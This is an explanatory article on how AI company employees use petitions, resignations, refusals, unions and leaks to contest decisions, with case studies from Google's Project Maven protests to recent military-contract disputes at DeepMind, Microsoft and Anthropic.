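# Employee protest and departures as a check on AI companies

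## How staff can oppose a company's decision, and how to tell whether it worked

In 2018, Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Staff at several companies have since opposed military contracts, safety practices they considered too weak, and political spending by their own executives. People see employees as a possible check on AI companies because employees notice risks early, often before anyone outside knows a system exists, and because their skills are scarce.

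How much power this gives them is disputed. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that some researchers had become nearly as influential in the debate over AI safety and regulation as the heads of the companies they work for. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, found that even relatively powerful software engineers with ethical concerns often could not resolve them, because their own position was precarious or the company's incentives worked against them. Part of the difference is that Curi wrote about a small group of scientists whom rival companies compete to hire, while Widder and colleagues studied software engineers more broadly.

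Five companies come up most often in these disputes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and is now a company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google builds the Gemini models, largely in its laboratory Google DeepMind, and also sells cloud computing to governments. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing to governments and armed forces, and is a major investor in OpenAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier AI companies, meaning companies that train the most capable general models.

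### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this kind of conflict come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examined how people respond when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied the idea of voice to people who work in AI. For an employee, exit means leaving because of a decision, whether or not they say so publicly. Voice means trying to change the decision from inside, by argument, petition or refusal.

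Resigning is simple and hard to ignore, but managers may not learn what the employee objected to, and they can always attribute the departure to a better offer elsewhere. Speaking up lets employees explain their objection, but it takes longer, requires allies, and may achieve nothing except to give them a reputation for being difficult.

Hirschman also argued that easy exit can weaken voice. His book started from the puzzle of why the Nigerian railway kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. His explanation was that the lorries drew away the customers who cared most about good service and who would have complained loudest if they had been stuck with the trains. Public money covered the lost revenue, so losing those customers put no financial pressure on the railway's managers either.

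The same thing can happen in a laboratory. Suppose that 10 of 100 researchers object strongly to a project and another 40 object mildly. If the ten leave for a rival in the first month, the company loses the people most likely to draft a petition, and the other forty have nobody to follow. The share of objectors falls only from 50% to 44%, but no strong objectors remain, even though nobody has changed their mind.

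Some people in the industry see exit more favourably. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "the best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet" (quoted by Belfield). He reasoned that researchers were scarce, so each had a lot of power. This is compatible with Hirschman's argument, since departures hurt a company directly if it cannot replace the people who leave, but otherwise mostly rid it of critics. Leaving over conscience is also not especially rare. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers as a whole.

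In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty is the attachment that keeps people in an organization they could leave. By delaying exit, it gives voice more time to work. It also strengthens a threat to leave, because managers have more reason to worry when a committed colleague makes it. The threat is believable only if exit is possible, but if exit is too easy, the critics will already have left.

*Taking voice seriously*, an article that looks back on the book after fifty years, argues that leaders respond to dissatisfied members when leaving is easy and also when it is impossible, because people who can't leave have a reason to organise. Leaders are less responsive when only some members can leave and the rest are too few or too divided to be heard. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a formal model in which customers are more likely to use voice in concentrated markets,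 where they have few other sellers to turn to, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. Their result only suggests what might happen at AI companies, because an employee who complains may risk a job, while a passenger who complains about a late flight risks nothing.

Hirschman's mechanism is also hard to observe from outside. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) points to some evidence that large AI companies had been taking on more military work with less resistance from staff. Resistance could have fallen because the objectors left, because opinion shifted, or because people became afraid to speak, and the drop in protest alone doesn't show which happened.

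### What an employee can do, from cheapest to costliest

Six tools cover most of what staff have tried. They are listed roughly in order of how much the person using them stands to lose, starting with the least.

1. Internal objection. The employee raises the matter with a manager, at a staff meeting or in the company's chat system. Where a company tolerates argument this costs little, and usually nobody outside ever hears of it. An exception is Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, whose account draws on internal messages from OpenAI.
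2. Petition. Signatures show managers how many people object, and numbers give each signer some protection, although a list of names also tells managers exactly who the objectors are. Some petitions go over the employer's head. In July 2026 a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation, as Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, reported.
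3. Refusal to do the work. The employee stays but will not take part in a project. If only a few refuse, the company can give the task to someone else, so refusal bites mainly when the project needs those particular people. It also seems to be uncommon. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 software developers in which over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most engineers said they would turn a blind eye when work put them in a compromising position.
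4. Public resignation. The employee leaves and says why. This gives up a salary and a seat in the room, and nobody can do it twice at the same company. It can still strengthen the voice of those who remain: when a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the AI race, key colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed the view, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.
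5. Joint threat to leave. A group tells the company that it will go unless a decision changes. If the company gives in, the threat costs its makers almost nothing. If the company holds out, they must either leave together or lose their credibility, and each of them depends on the others to keep their word. An outside employer willing to hire the whole group makes the threat much easier to believe.
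6. Disclosure to outsiders. The employee takes information to a regulator, a lawmaker, a court or a journalist. Someone who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person able to act on it is a whistleblower, and the law protects some such reports and not others. The possible price includes dismissal, a lawsuit and trouble finding the next job, and some of it can fall on a person who has already left.

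The order is only approximate. A researcher whom rival companies want to hire may risk less by resigning in public than a junior colleague risks by signing a petition. Retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern, can also harm an employee who took a step that seemed low-risk at the time.

### How pay and contracts raise the cost

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning shares or rights to a portion of profits. The equity usually vests, which means employees earn it gradually as they work at the company.

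An employee who has a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years and resigns after eighteen months keeps $750,000 and gives up $1.25 million. If the company's value has tripled, the part given up is worth $3.75 million, so the cost of leaving on principle rises with the company's success. Vested equity, the part already earned, can also tie employees to the company, because shares in a private company have no open market and their holder may have to wait for a sale that the company arranges or permits.

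Equity also affects employees who do not plan to leave, because a protest that damages the company lowers the value of the protesters' own holdings. But an employee who has already cashed out a large holding can afford to walk out, and the most sought-after researchers can negotiate better terms when they join. Curi reported that competition for these researchers in 2025 had pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that their perks included favourable vesting schedules. The pay system can therefore leave a few people much freer to object than many of their colleagues.

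An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement promises not to reveal the company's non-public information, and the promise normally continues after the job ends. Belfield counted these agreements among the main weaknesses in the bargaining position of AI staff, because they limit what even former employees can say in public. Companies have ordinary reasons for them, such as protecting trade secrets and customers' data, but the evidence for a safety concern is often non-public too. A former employee may be free to say that the company takes too many risks but not to describe the test result that led to that opinion, so outsiders hear the opinion without the evidence for it. A nondisparagement clause goes further and forbids criticism of the company even when it is based only on public facts.

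### Outcome, credit and duration

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which workers, campaigners, regulators or people affected by an AI system made demands of those responsible for it. It found that success was "often partial, reversible, or limited in scope". Calling a protest simply a success or a failure would obscure these differences, as well as the question of who caused the change. Three tests help to separate these issues.

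The test of outcome compares what staff asked for with what the company did. The table shows the four possible results, using the example of employees who want their company to cancel a contract.

| Outcome | Meaning | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The company drops or undoes the decision | It cancels the contract |
| Partial change | The company keeps the decision but alters its terms in the direction staff asked for | It keeps the contract but rules out use in weapons |
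| Procedural concession | The company adds a policy, committee or reporting channel and leaves the decision in place | It sets up an ethics committee and carries on with the contract |
| No visible change | Nothing that outsiders can observe has changed | It carries on with the contract |

Procedural concessions need their own category because a company can announce one quickly and easily. One of the responses that Pi and colleagues identified is "strategic concession and delay", which includes making minor adjustments while leaving a flawed system largely in place. A procedural concession such as a committee is not always a sham, and if the committee later blocks a project, that decision counts as a separate change.

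The last row counts only visible changes. Pi and colleagues worked from public sources and acknowledge that these may not show measures an organisation takes internally. Managers may also drop an idea before announcing it because they expect their own engineers to oppose it. The count leaves out that influence, but it also leaves out objections that staff raised privately and lost. Counting those would lower the success rate, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

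The hardest test is whether staff pressure caused the change. It was the main cause if the company would probably have stuck to its original decision without it. It was one of several causes if customers, lawmakers, the press or cost pushed the same way and also made a difference. If nothing but timing connects the protest to the change, the protest only came first. The best evidence is a record from the time in which the decision-makers give their reasons. Timing alone is the weakest evidence, and later testimony falls in between, because organisers like to claim victories and executives have a motive to deny giving in, since admitting it might encourage the next protest.

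OpenAI's move towards accepting regulation shows how hard it is to tell whether staff pressure worked. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. A company spokesperson said that the technology itself and how fast it was advancing ultimately drove its policy positions. Sources close to the AI companies said that executives had adapted to a growing political backlash and preferred to shape the rules because some regulation looked inevitable. These accounts can all be partly true. On that evidence, staff pressure was one of several causes, and calling it the main one would require proof that the other pressures were not enough.

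A change passes the duration test if it held for two years. That threshold is a convention, long enough for press attention to fade and for many contracts or policies to come up for review. A change made after early December 2024 is too recent to have passed, though it may already have failed. The two years should start when the company acts, not when it promises to. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat carrying out a promise as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. In one of their cases, people in Idaho who challenged the state's formula for setting Medicaid budgets won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully put it in place when the researchers wrote their 2026 paper.

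An invented case shows how the tests combine. A company with 2,000 employees agrees in January to supply a police force with software that finds faces in live street footage. In March, 600 employees sign a petition against the contract. A newspaper reports the petition in April, and in May the city council threatens to withhold funding for the contract. In June the company keeps the contract but removes live search, allowing searches only of recorded footage in serious cases. It also appoints an ethics panel. Minutes of the June meeting list both the petition and the council's threat as reasons. Sixteen months later the company renews the contract and restores live search.

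The outcome is a partial change; the ethics panel is an additional procedural concession and does not raise the grade. Staff pressure was one of several causes. The change lasted sixteen months, eight months too short to pass the test of duration. Different evidence in the minutes would alter only how much credit staff receive. If the minutes showed that the chief executive had settled on the limits in February, staff could claim no credit, because the petition would have come after the decision, though before the announcement. If they showed instead that the only engineers able to build live search had refused to do so, that the company could find no one else, and that it would otherwise have defied the council, staff pressure would be the main cause of the change.

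## Internal petitions at Google, 2018 to 2019

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would pick out vehicles, people and buildings in the footage so that analysts knew where to look. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted to work with Google more than any other company. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. By her account, Cukor tried DeepMind first and got no reply, then made no progress with Google Brain, another Google research lab. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, agreed to work with him.

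Google agreed in September 2017 to work on Maven for 18 months, and kept its role quiet. The formal contract went to ECS Federal, a Virginia firm, and barred press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted internal messages from that month. In them, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million. She expected spending of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took that as Google's future revenue, although Black could also have meant the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme. She also linked Maven to a much larger deal, apparently the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

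The people on that email thread already disagreed about secrecy. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if the press decided Google was secretly building weapons, and she urged colleagues to protect the company's image. Black thought the news would get out anyway and preferred that Google release it on its own terms, but Google announced nothing.

### How staff found out and what they asked for

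According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), most staff outside the cloud division learned of the contract in February 2018, five months after Google signed it, when questions began to spread on internal message boards. The article also described a smaller revolt early that year, in which a group of influential engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that keeps one customer's data on hardware physically separate from everyone else's. Agencies that handle secrets often want one, so the refusal threatened Google's chances of winning sensitive military work. After hearing the engineers out, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature. Like-minded colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine and treated them as heroes.

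Gizmodo and The Intercept broke the Maven story in March. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, and said the contract was worth only $9 million. Google also said it was providing only open-source software. Gizmodo pointed out that the military could have kept using that software without Google's help. Academics who later took up the staff's cause disputed Google's claim. Their *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published by ICRAC, a committee that campaigns for limits on military robots, said that Google was also supplying engineering.

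The staff letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, became public in early April, and IT-Online (2018) printed the text. The signers asked Google to cancel Maven immediately and to write, publish and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They answered Greene by pointing out that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with the tasks she had ruled out. Besides raising moral objections, they told Pichai that Maven would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, and they rejected the defence that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part.

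More than 3,000 employees had signed the petition when the *New York Times* reported on it in April (Fortune, 2018). Nearly 4,000 had signed by mid-May and more than 4,000 in June, which Bloomberg put at roughly 5% of full-time staff.

In mid-May about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. They wrote accounts of their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. Some objected to any use of AI in drone warfare, while others complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. One could no longer honestly recommend Google to anyone and wondered why they were still there. The pressure seemed to have achieved little by then, as Google was still defending Maven and was a leading contender for JEDI.

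At about the same time, more than 90 academics supported the employees with a letter calling on Google to end its work on Maven and back a treaty banning autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Lilly Irani, who co-wrote the letter, had worked at Google. More than 700 academics had signed by 1 June, and the Software Ethics Casebook, a teaching resource, gives a later figure of more than a thousand.

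The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May. The next morning, at a weekly meeting of the cloud division, Greene said Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that she told staff "there will be no follow-on to Maven". On 7 June Google published a set of AI principles, with a list of applications it would not pursue.

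### Why the petition worked

Management can easily ignore a petition that 95% of staff have not signed. Several features of Google in 2018 made this one harder to ignore, though the evidence for some of them is thin.

Google's staff could communicate easily and openly through message boards and mailing lists that reached far beyond their own teams, and Greene hosted sessions where speakers argued for and against Maven. Employees also had reason to think that objecting could work. In 2015, staff and users got Google to give up a ban on sexually explicit material on its blogging service. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, engineers met with Hölzle and threatened to resign over allegations that Google had helped the government, and he told them he supported them. Employees therefore risked little by signing a petition, and newspapers had another story each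 time the number of signatures rose.

Leaks then made it difficult for managers to respond. On 8 June Greene admitted in an internal note that her figure of $9 million had been wrong. She said she regretted not correcting it sooner, but that a correction would have leaked and started another round of press coverage. Her silence gave employees who read the real figures in the press one more reason to distrust her. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who resigned in April, told Bloomberg that management seemed surprised by how controversial the contract was.

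The leadership was not united either. Li had seen the danger to the company's reputation months before the story broke, and Hölzle had already conceded to the nine engineers on the air gap. The feature was not technically very difficult, and Google could easily have found others to build it, so the engineers' standing among colleagues probably mattered more than their skills. Overruling such admired engineers would have started the argument that management wanted to avoid.

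The threat to recruitment is the hardest part to verify. The letter's signers asserted it, and one employee said they could no longer recommend Google, but nobody published figures showing that candidates were turning the company down. A dozen resignations could not have directly hurt a company of roughly 80,000 people, so if they mattered, it was as news and as a warning of what might follow.

The best evidence of how much credit employees deserve for Google's decision is Greene's explanation at the 1 June meeting. Three people told Gizmodo that she said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduced the report. The backlash came from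 journalists and academics as well as staff, but this outside pressure depended heavily on the pressure from inside. Reporters relied on employees and leaked documents, and the academics wrote explicitly in support of Google's workers.

Staff pressure was the main cause of Google's decision not to renew the contract. A sceptic could reply that Google gave up very little, because the contract was small and was going to end anyway. Greene told staff that the company had always described it as an 18-month deal. But her sales team had treated those 18 months as the start of a much larger business, and in May Google was still defending the work. Without the protest, it would probably have sought a follow-on contract.

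### What Google kept

Google refused the demand for immediate cancellation. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that Google worked on Maven for another nine months and that its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. The outcome was still a reversal, because Google dropped the business its staff opposed, but it came slowly, and the Pentagon got everything it had paid for.

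Google partly met the second demand, for a policy against all warfare technology. In its principles, it ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and those whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. In the same document, it said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

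The new "principal purpose" test might have allowed a contract like Maven, because Google had always described Maven as software that flagged images for people to review. An email from Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, supports this reading. The Intercept (2019) reported in the contract's final month that Walker had told staff that another technology company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement under the process the company created after the protest.

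The employees' role in the principles is also less clear than their role in ending the contract. When word of Maven spread in late February, before the petition became public, a Google spokesperson said the company was already drafting policies on the use of machine learning. Employees waited months for the draft, and no one outside the company knows whether its early versions contained a ban on weapons. Staff pressure was one of several causes. It very likely sped up publication and may well have made the wording stricter.

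### JEDI and the return to defence work

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quoted a spokesperson as saying that Google could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not hold.

Both reasons have some connection with staff dissent, since the principles came out of the Maven dispute and the certifications depended partly on features such as the air gap. But staff pressure was at most one of several causes of Google's withdrawal from JEDI, and probably not the largest. Other facts point to an ordinary commercial decision. Amazon and Microsoft already held the higher certificates for sensitive and classified data and had built separate government clouds, while Google had only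 a "moderate" approval. The Pentagon also wanted a single supplier. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* quoted a further statement in which Google said it would have offered to do portions of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, which a company rejecting the contract on principle would be unlikely to say.

Google also kept seeking work from the Pentagon. Pichai had visited it privately at the end of September to repair relations, according to Data Center Dynamics. In the week of the withdrawal, Black said Google was "heavily pursuing" government contracts open to more than one cloud supplier (Edwards, 2018). The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which was designed for several suppliers. In December 2022 it chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share the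 new contract, which had a ceiling of $9 billion. Google's AI principles were still in force, and general cloud services did not breach them.

The pledge on weapons and surveillance stayed in place after most of the people who had argued about it in 2018 had left Google. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) shows that it was still on the company's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed it on 4 February. When reporters asked why, a spokesperson pointed them to a company blog post which said that democracies should lead in AI development, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025). The removal came two weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Press reports mentioned the two events together, but nobody has produced evidence that one led to the other.

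Google replaced the list of forbidden applications with a promise of due diligence to align its work with user goals, social responsibility and principles of international law and human rights. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new reference to human rights almost meaningless. An employee could use the old list to show that a proposed contract was forbidden, but a promise of diligence doesn't establish in advance which contracts are forbidden. Two weeks later, lawmakers complained to Pichai in a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025) that Google seemed to have reversed a key promise.

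The pledge had lasted almost six years and eight months, so it easily passes the two-year test of duration. It also shows the limits of that test, because when Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, objectors could no longer cite the 2018 wording. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that organising had also become harder. A former employee who had resigned over Maven attributed this partly to Google shutting down many internal mailing lists after the protest.

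### Who took over Maven

The decision not to renew passes the duration test, since Google did not return as a main supplier in the two years after March 2019, but the programme continued without it. Another company took over maintenance of Google's algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reported that Microsoft and Amazon had stepped in. According to leaked emails from 2017, Amazon's cloud already carried some Maven work, and the staff letter had named both companies as participants.

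Palantir, a data analysis company with a long history of military work, benefited most from Google's departure. Cukor had hoped that Google would build what Manson described to Hendrix as a kind of Google Earth for war, a map on which commanders could see everything the software had found. When Google left, Cukor took the idea to Palantir, which built a pilot over about six months. This became Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for finding and choosing targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the system's growth. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion and the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. In 2026 American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

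Google's withdrawal may still have slowed the project, and Kraus calls it a major setback. One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, arguing that better AI would have recognised them as civilians. That claim is impossible to check. The military did not use Maven in that strike, and more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Still, staff who stop their own company's work do not control what happens next, and some people who disagree with them believe the delay led to deaths.

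The protest worked for a time for the many signers who objected to Google being "in the business of war", but anyone who hoped to keep AI out of drone warfare needed other companies to refuse as well. The Tech Workers Coalition, a group of industry activists, had recognized this in April 2018, when it circulated a petition asking Amazon and IBM to turn down Pentagon work too.

### Dragonfly

In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google was planning a censored version of its search engine for China, called Dragonfly. Google had stopped censoring search results there in 2010.

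About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter that month asking for enough information to judge the ethics of their own work and a say in how the company reviewed such projects. Unlike the Maven petitioners, they did not ask Google to cancel the project. A second letter, in late November, did call for cancellation. The employees who wrote it published it under their own names, and several hundred colleagues added theirs. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned and said he knew of a handful of others who had done the same.

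Data Center Dynamics noted that Dragonfly would probably breach several of Google's new AI principles, including those on surveillance and human rights. Staff could therefore accuse management of breaking its own published rules, which is easier than persuading it to adopt new ones.

Outside pressure was much broader than in the Maven case. In August, human rights organisations sent Pichai an open letter that praised the employees who had alerted the public (RSF, *Open Letter to Google on Reported Plans to Launch a Censored Search*, 2018). In October Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, called on Google to end Dragonfly. Some 50 organisations wrote again on 11 December (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018), just before Pichai appeared in Congress, where he said that Google had no plans at that time to launch search in China. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate hearing that the company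 had terminated the project.

Dragonfly may have ended for two reasons other than the petitions. Google could not have launched the service without the Chinese government's approval, and it never announced that it had any. The Intercept reported in December 2018 that members of Google's privacy team had objected when they learned that Dragonfly's engineers were using search data from a Chinese website the company owned. Google then cut off access to the data, which the engineers needed to develop the product, and moved some of them to other work. If that account is right, the project was stopped mainly by a few specialists whose approval the company's procedures required, and who used their influence as employees much less publicly than the signers of an open letter.

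Dragonfly counts as a reversal, although Google had always described the project as exploratory. Staff pressure was one of several causes, as politicians and rights groups were also pressing Google to drop it. No record has emerged of Google's leaders explaining the decision. Two years after the Senate hearing, Google had still not revived the project.

### The external ethics council

By the spring of 2019 relations between Google's management and staff were poor. Thousands of employees had walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and Fortune described months of earlier clashes over business decisions made in secret. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on difficult questions under its AI principles. The council was to meet four times that year.

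Two of the appointments were controversial. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, and critics objected to her statements about transgender people and to the foundation's positions on immigration and climate change. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and her appointment revived the argument about military work. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew from the council within days. On 1 April a group of employees published a petition for James's removal, and more than 2,000 colleagues signed it. On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google dissolved the council, saying it could not function as intended in the current environment.

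This protest got the fastest result of the three, and Google went further than the petitioners had asked. They wanted one member removed, and Google closed the whole council. Removing her would have opened Google to accusations of purging a conservative when Republicans in Congress were already accusing it of political bias. Keeping her would have meant continued protest and perhaps more withdrawals. Closing the council avoided that choice, and Google lost little by it because the members had not yet met.

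Google reversed its decision and never reconvened the council. Staff pressure was one of several causes and, given the timing, perhaps the largest. Acquisti had left before the petition appeared, and academics and campaigners outside the company were attacking the same appointments. Google did not say in its statement whose objections had decided the matter.

The reversal also removed a possible check on the company. The council's members would have been outsiders whom Google could not fire for speaking out, although the council had no power to block anything and some critics dismissed it from the start as public relations. After 4 April, Google's own reviewers continued to interpret the AI principles. Only weeks earlier, they had approved the arrangement for Maven's new contractor.

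## Protests against military contracts, 2024 to 2026

When Google gave up Project Maven, the Pentagon lost the supplier it had most wanted. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks, so no single company could deprive it of the technology by refusing. Even so, staff at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI petitioned again, and some also turned to unions, staged occupations or resigned.

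### The DeepMind letter and the union

Staff at Google DeepMind could appeal to a promise from 2014, when Google bought the London laboratory and DeepMind's leaders obtained a commitment that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. The laboratory gradually lost its independence. An ethics board that its leaders had hoped would govern the technology met only once, their bid for more autonomy failed in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain. Google Cloud went on to sell DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, including Israel's Ministry of Defense.

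Nearly 200 people, about 5% of DeepMind's staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024, which TIME obtained. They cited reports about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel, but stressed that their letter was not about any particular conflict. Google had dismissed dozens of employees a month before the letter, after protests against Nimbus. The signers asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users, and to create a body to keep such customers away in future.

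Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. But the signers were worried about what customers did with general-purpose models, and several Google workers told TIME that the company could see little of how governments used its cloud. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the three demands.

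On 5 May 2026, a week after news broke that Google had signed a classified contract with the Pentagon, some Google DeepMind staff in the UK asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined the request on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

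A union official complained that managers had left the talks to the human resources department and that the department treated them as a box-ticking exercise. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles recognition disputes, to trigger a ballot that would bind the company (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). At the start of December staff expected to vote soon, and the unions would need a simple majority of those voting. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) put the number of employees the union would represent at 1,200, compared with 1,000 in earlier reports.

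Winning the ballot would not give staff a say over military contracts. British law obliges an employer to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and holiday, and Google described the request in those terms. The organisers want more, including a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that lets armies automate killing. Google could recognise the union and still decline to discuss that right. Members would certainly gain a permanent organisation with legal standing, which a petition doesn't provide. Unions are also getting easier access to Google's staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under a new law, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices.

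### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft employees began organising in 2024 as No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service. They petitioned Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military. When that failed, they interrupted executives' speeches, including at the company's fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025. In May, Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that Israel's military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft dismissed several of the people involved in the protests.

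On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 was using Azure to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered an outside review nine days later. On 25 September Smith told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

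This was a partial change, since the campaign wanted Microsoft to stop serving the Israeli military altogether and the company kept its other contracts. The press investigation was the main cause. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, and he thanked the newspaper for its reporting. He did not credit the protesters. That omission proves little on its own, but they had campaigned for more than a year without getting any service withdrawn, and Microsoft acted only after the newspaper's report. The campaign may still have made the report harder for Microsoft to ignore, which would make staff pressure one of several causes.

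Employees may also have helped by talking to reporters. The Guardian relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on interviews with people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The people inside Microsoft who talked to the Guardian probably did more to change the company's decision than the people who occupied Smith's office, though some may have done both.

The change will not be two years old until September 2027, and its effect on surveillance is doubtful. The Guardian later reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to store them with Amazon.

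### "Any lawful purpose"

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner, a research scientist, tried to stop Google from agreeing. Under such a contract, the government can use a model for anything the law permits, and the supplier cannot rule out a use it finds dangerous or wrong.

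Anthropic already had a $200 million Pentagon contract that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In the last week of February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until Friday to drop both restrictions. If it refused, he would cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

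Anthropic refused on Thursday 26 February. It called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security. The Pentagon then applied the label and ordered the military and its contractors to phase out Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to court. Its management made the decision to refuse, and there is no public evidence that staff had to push for it.

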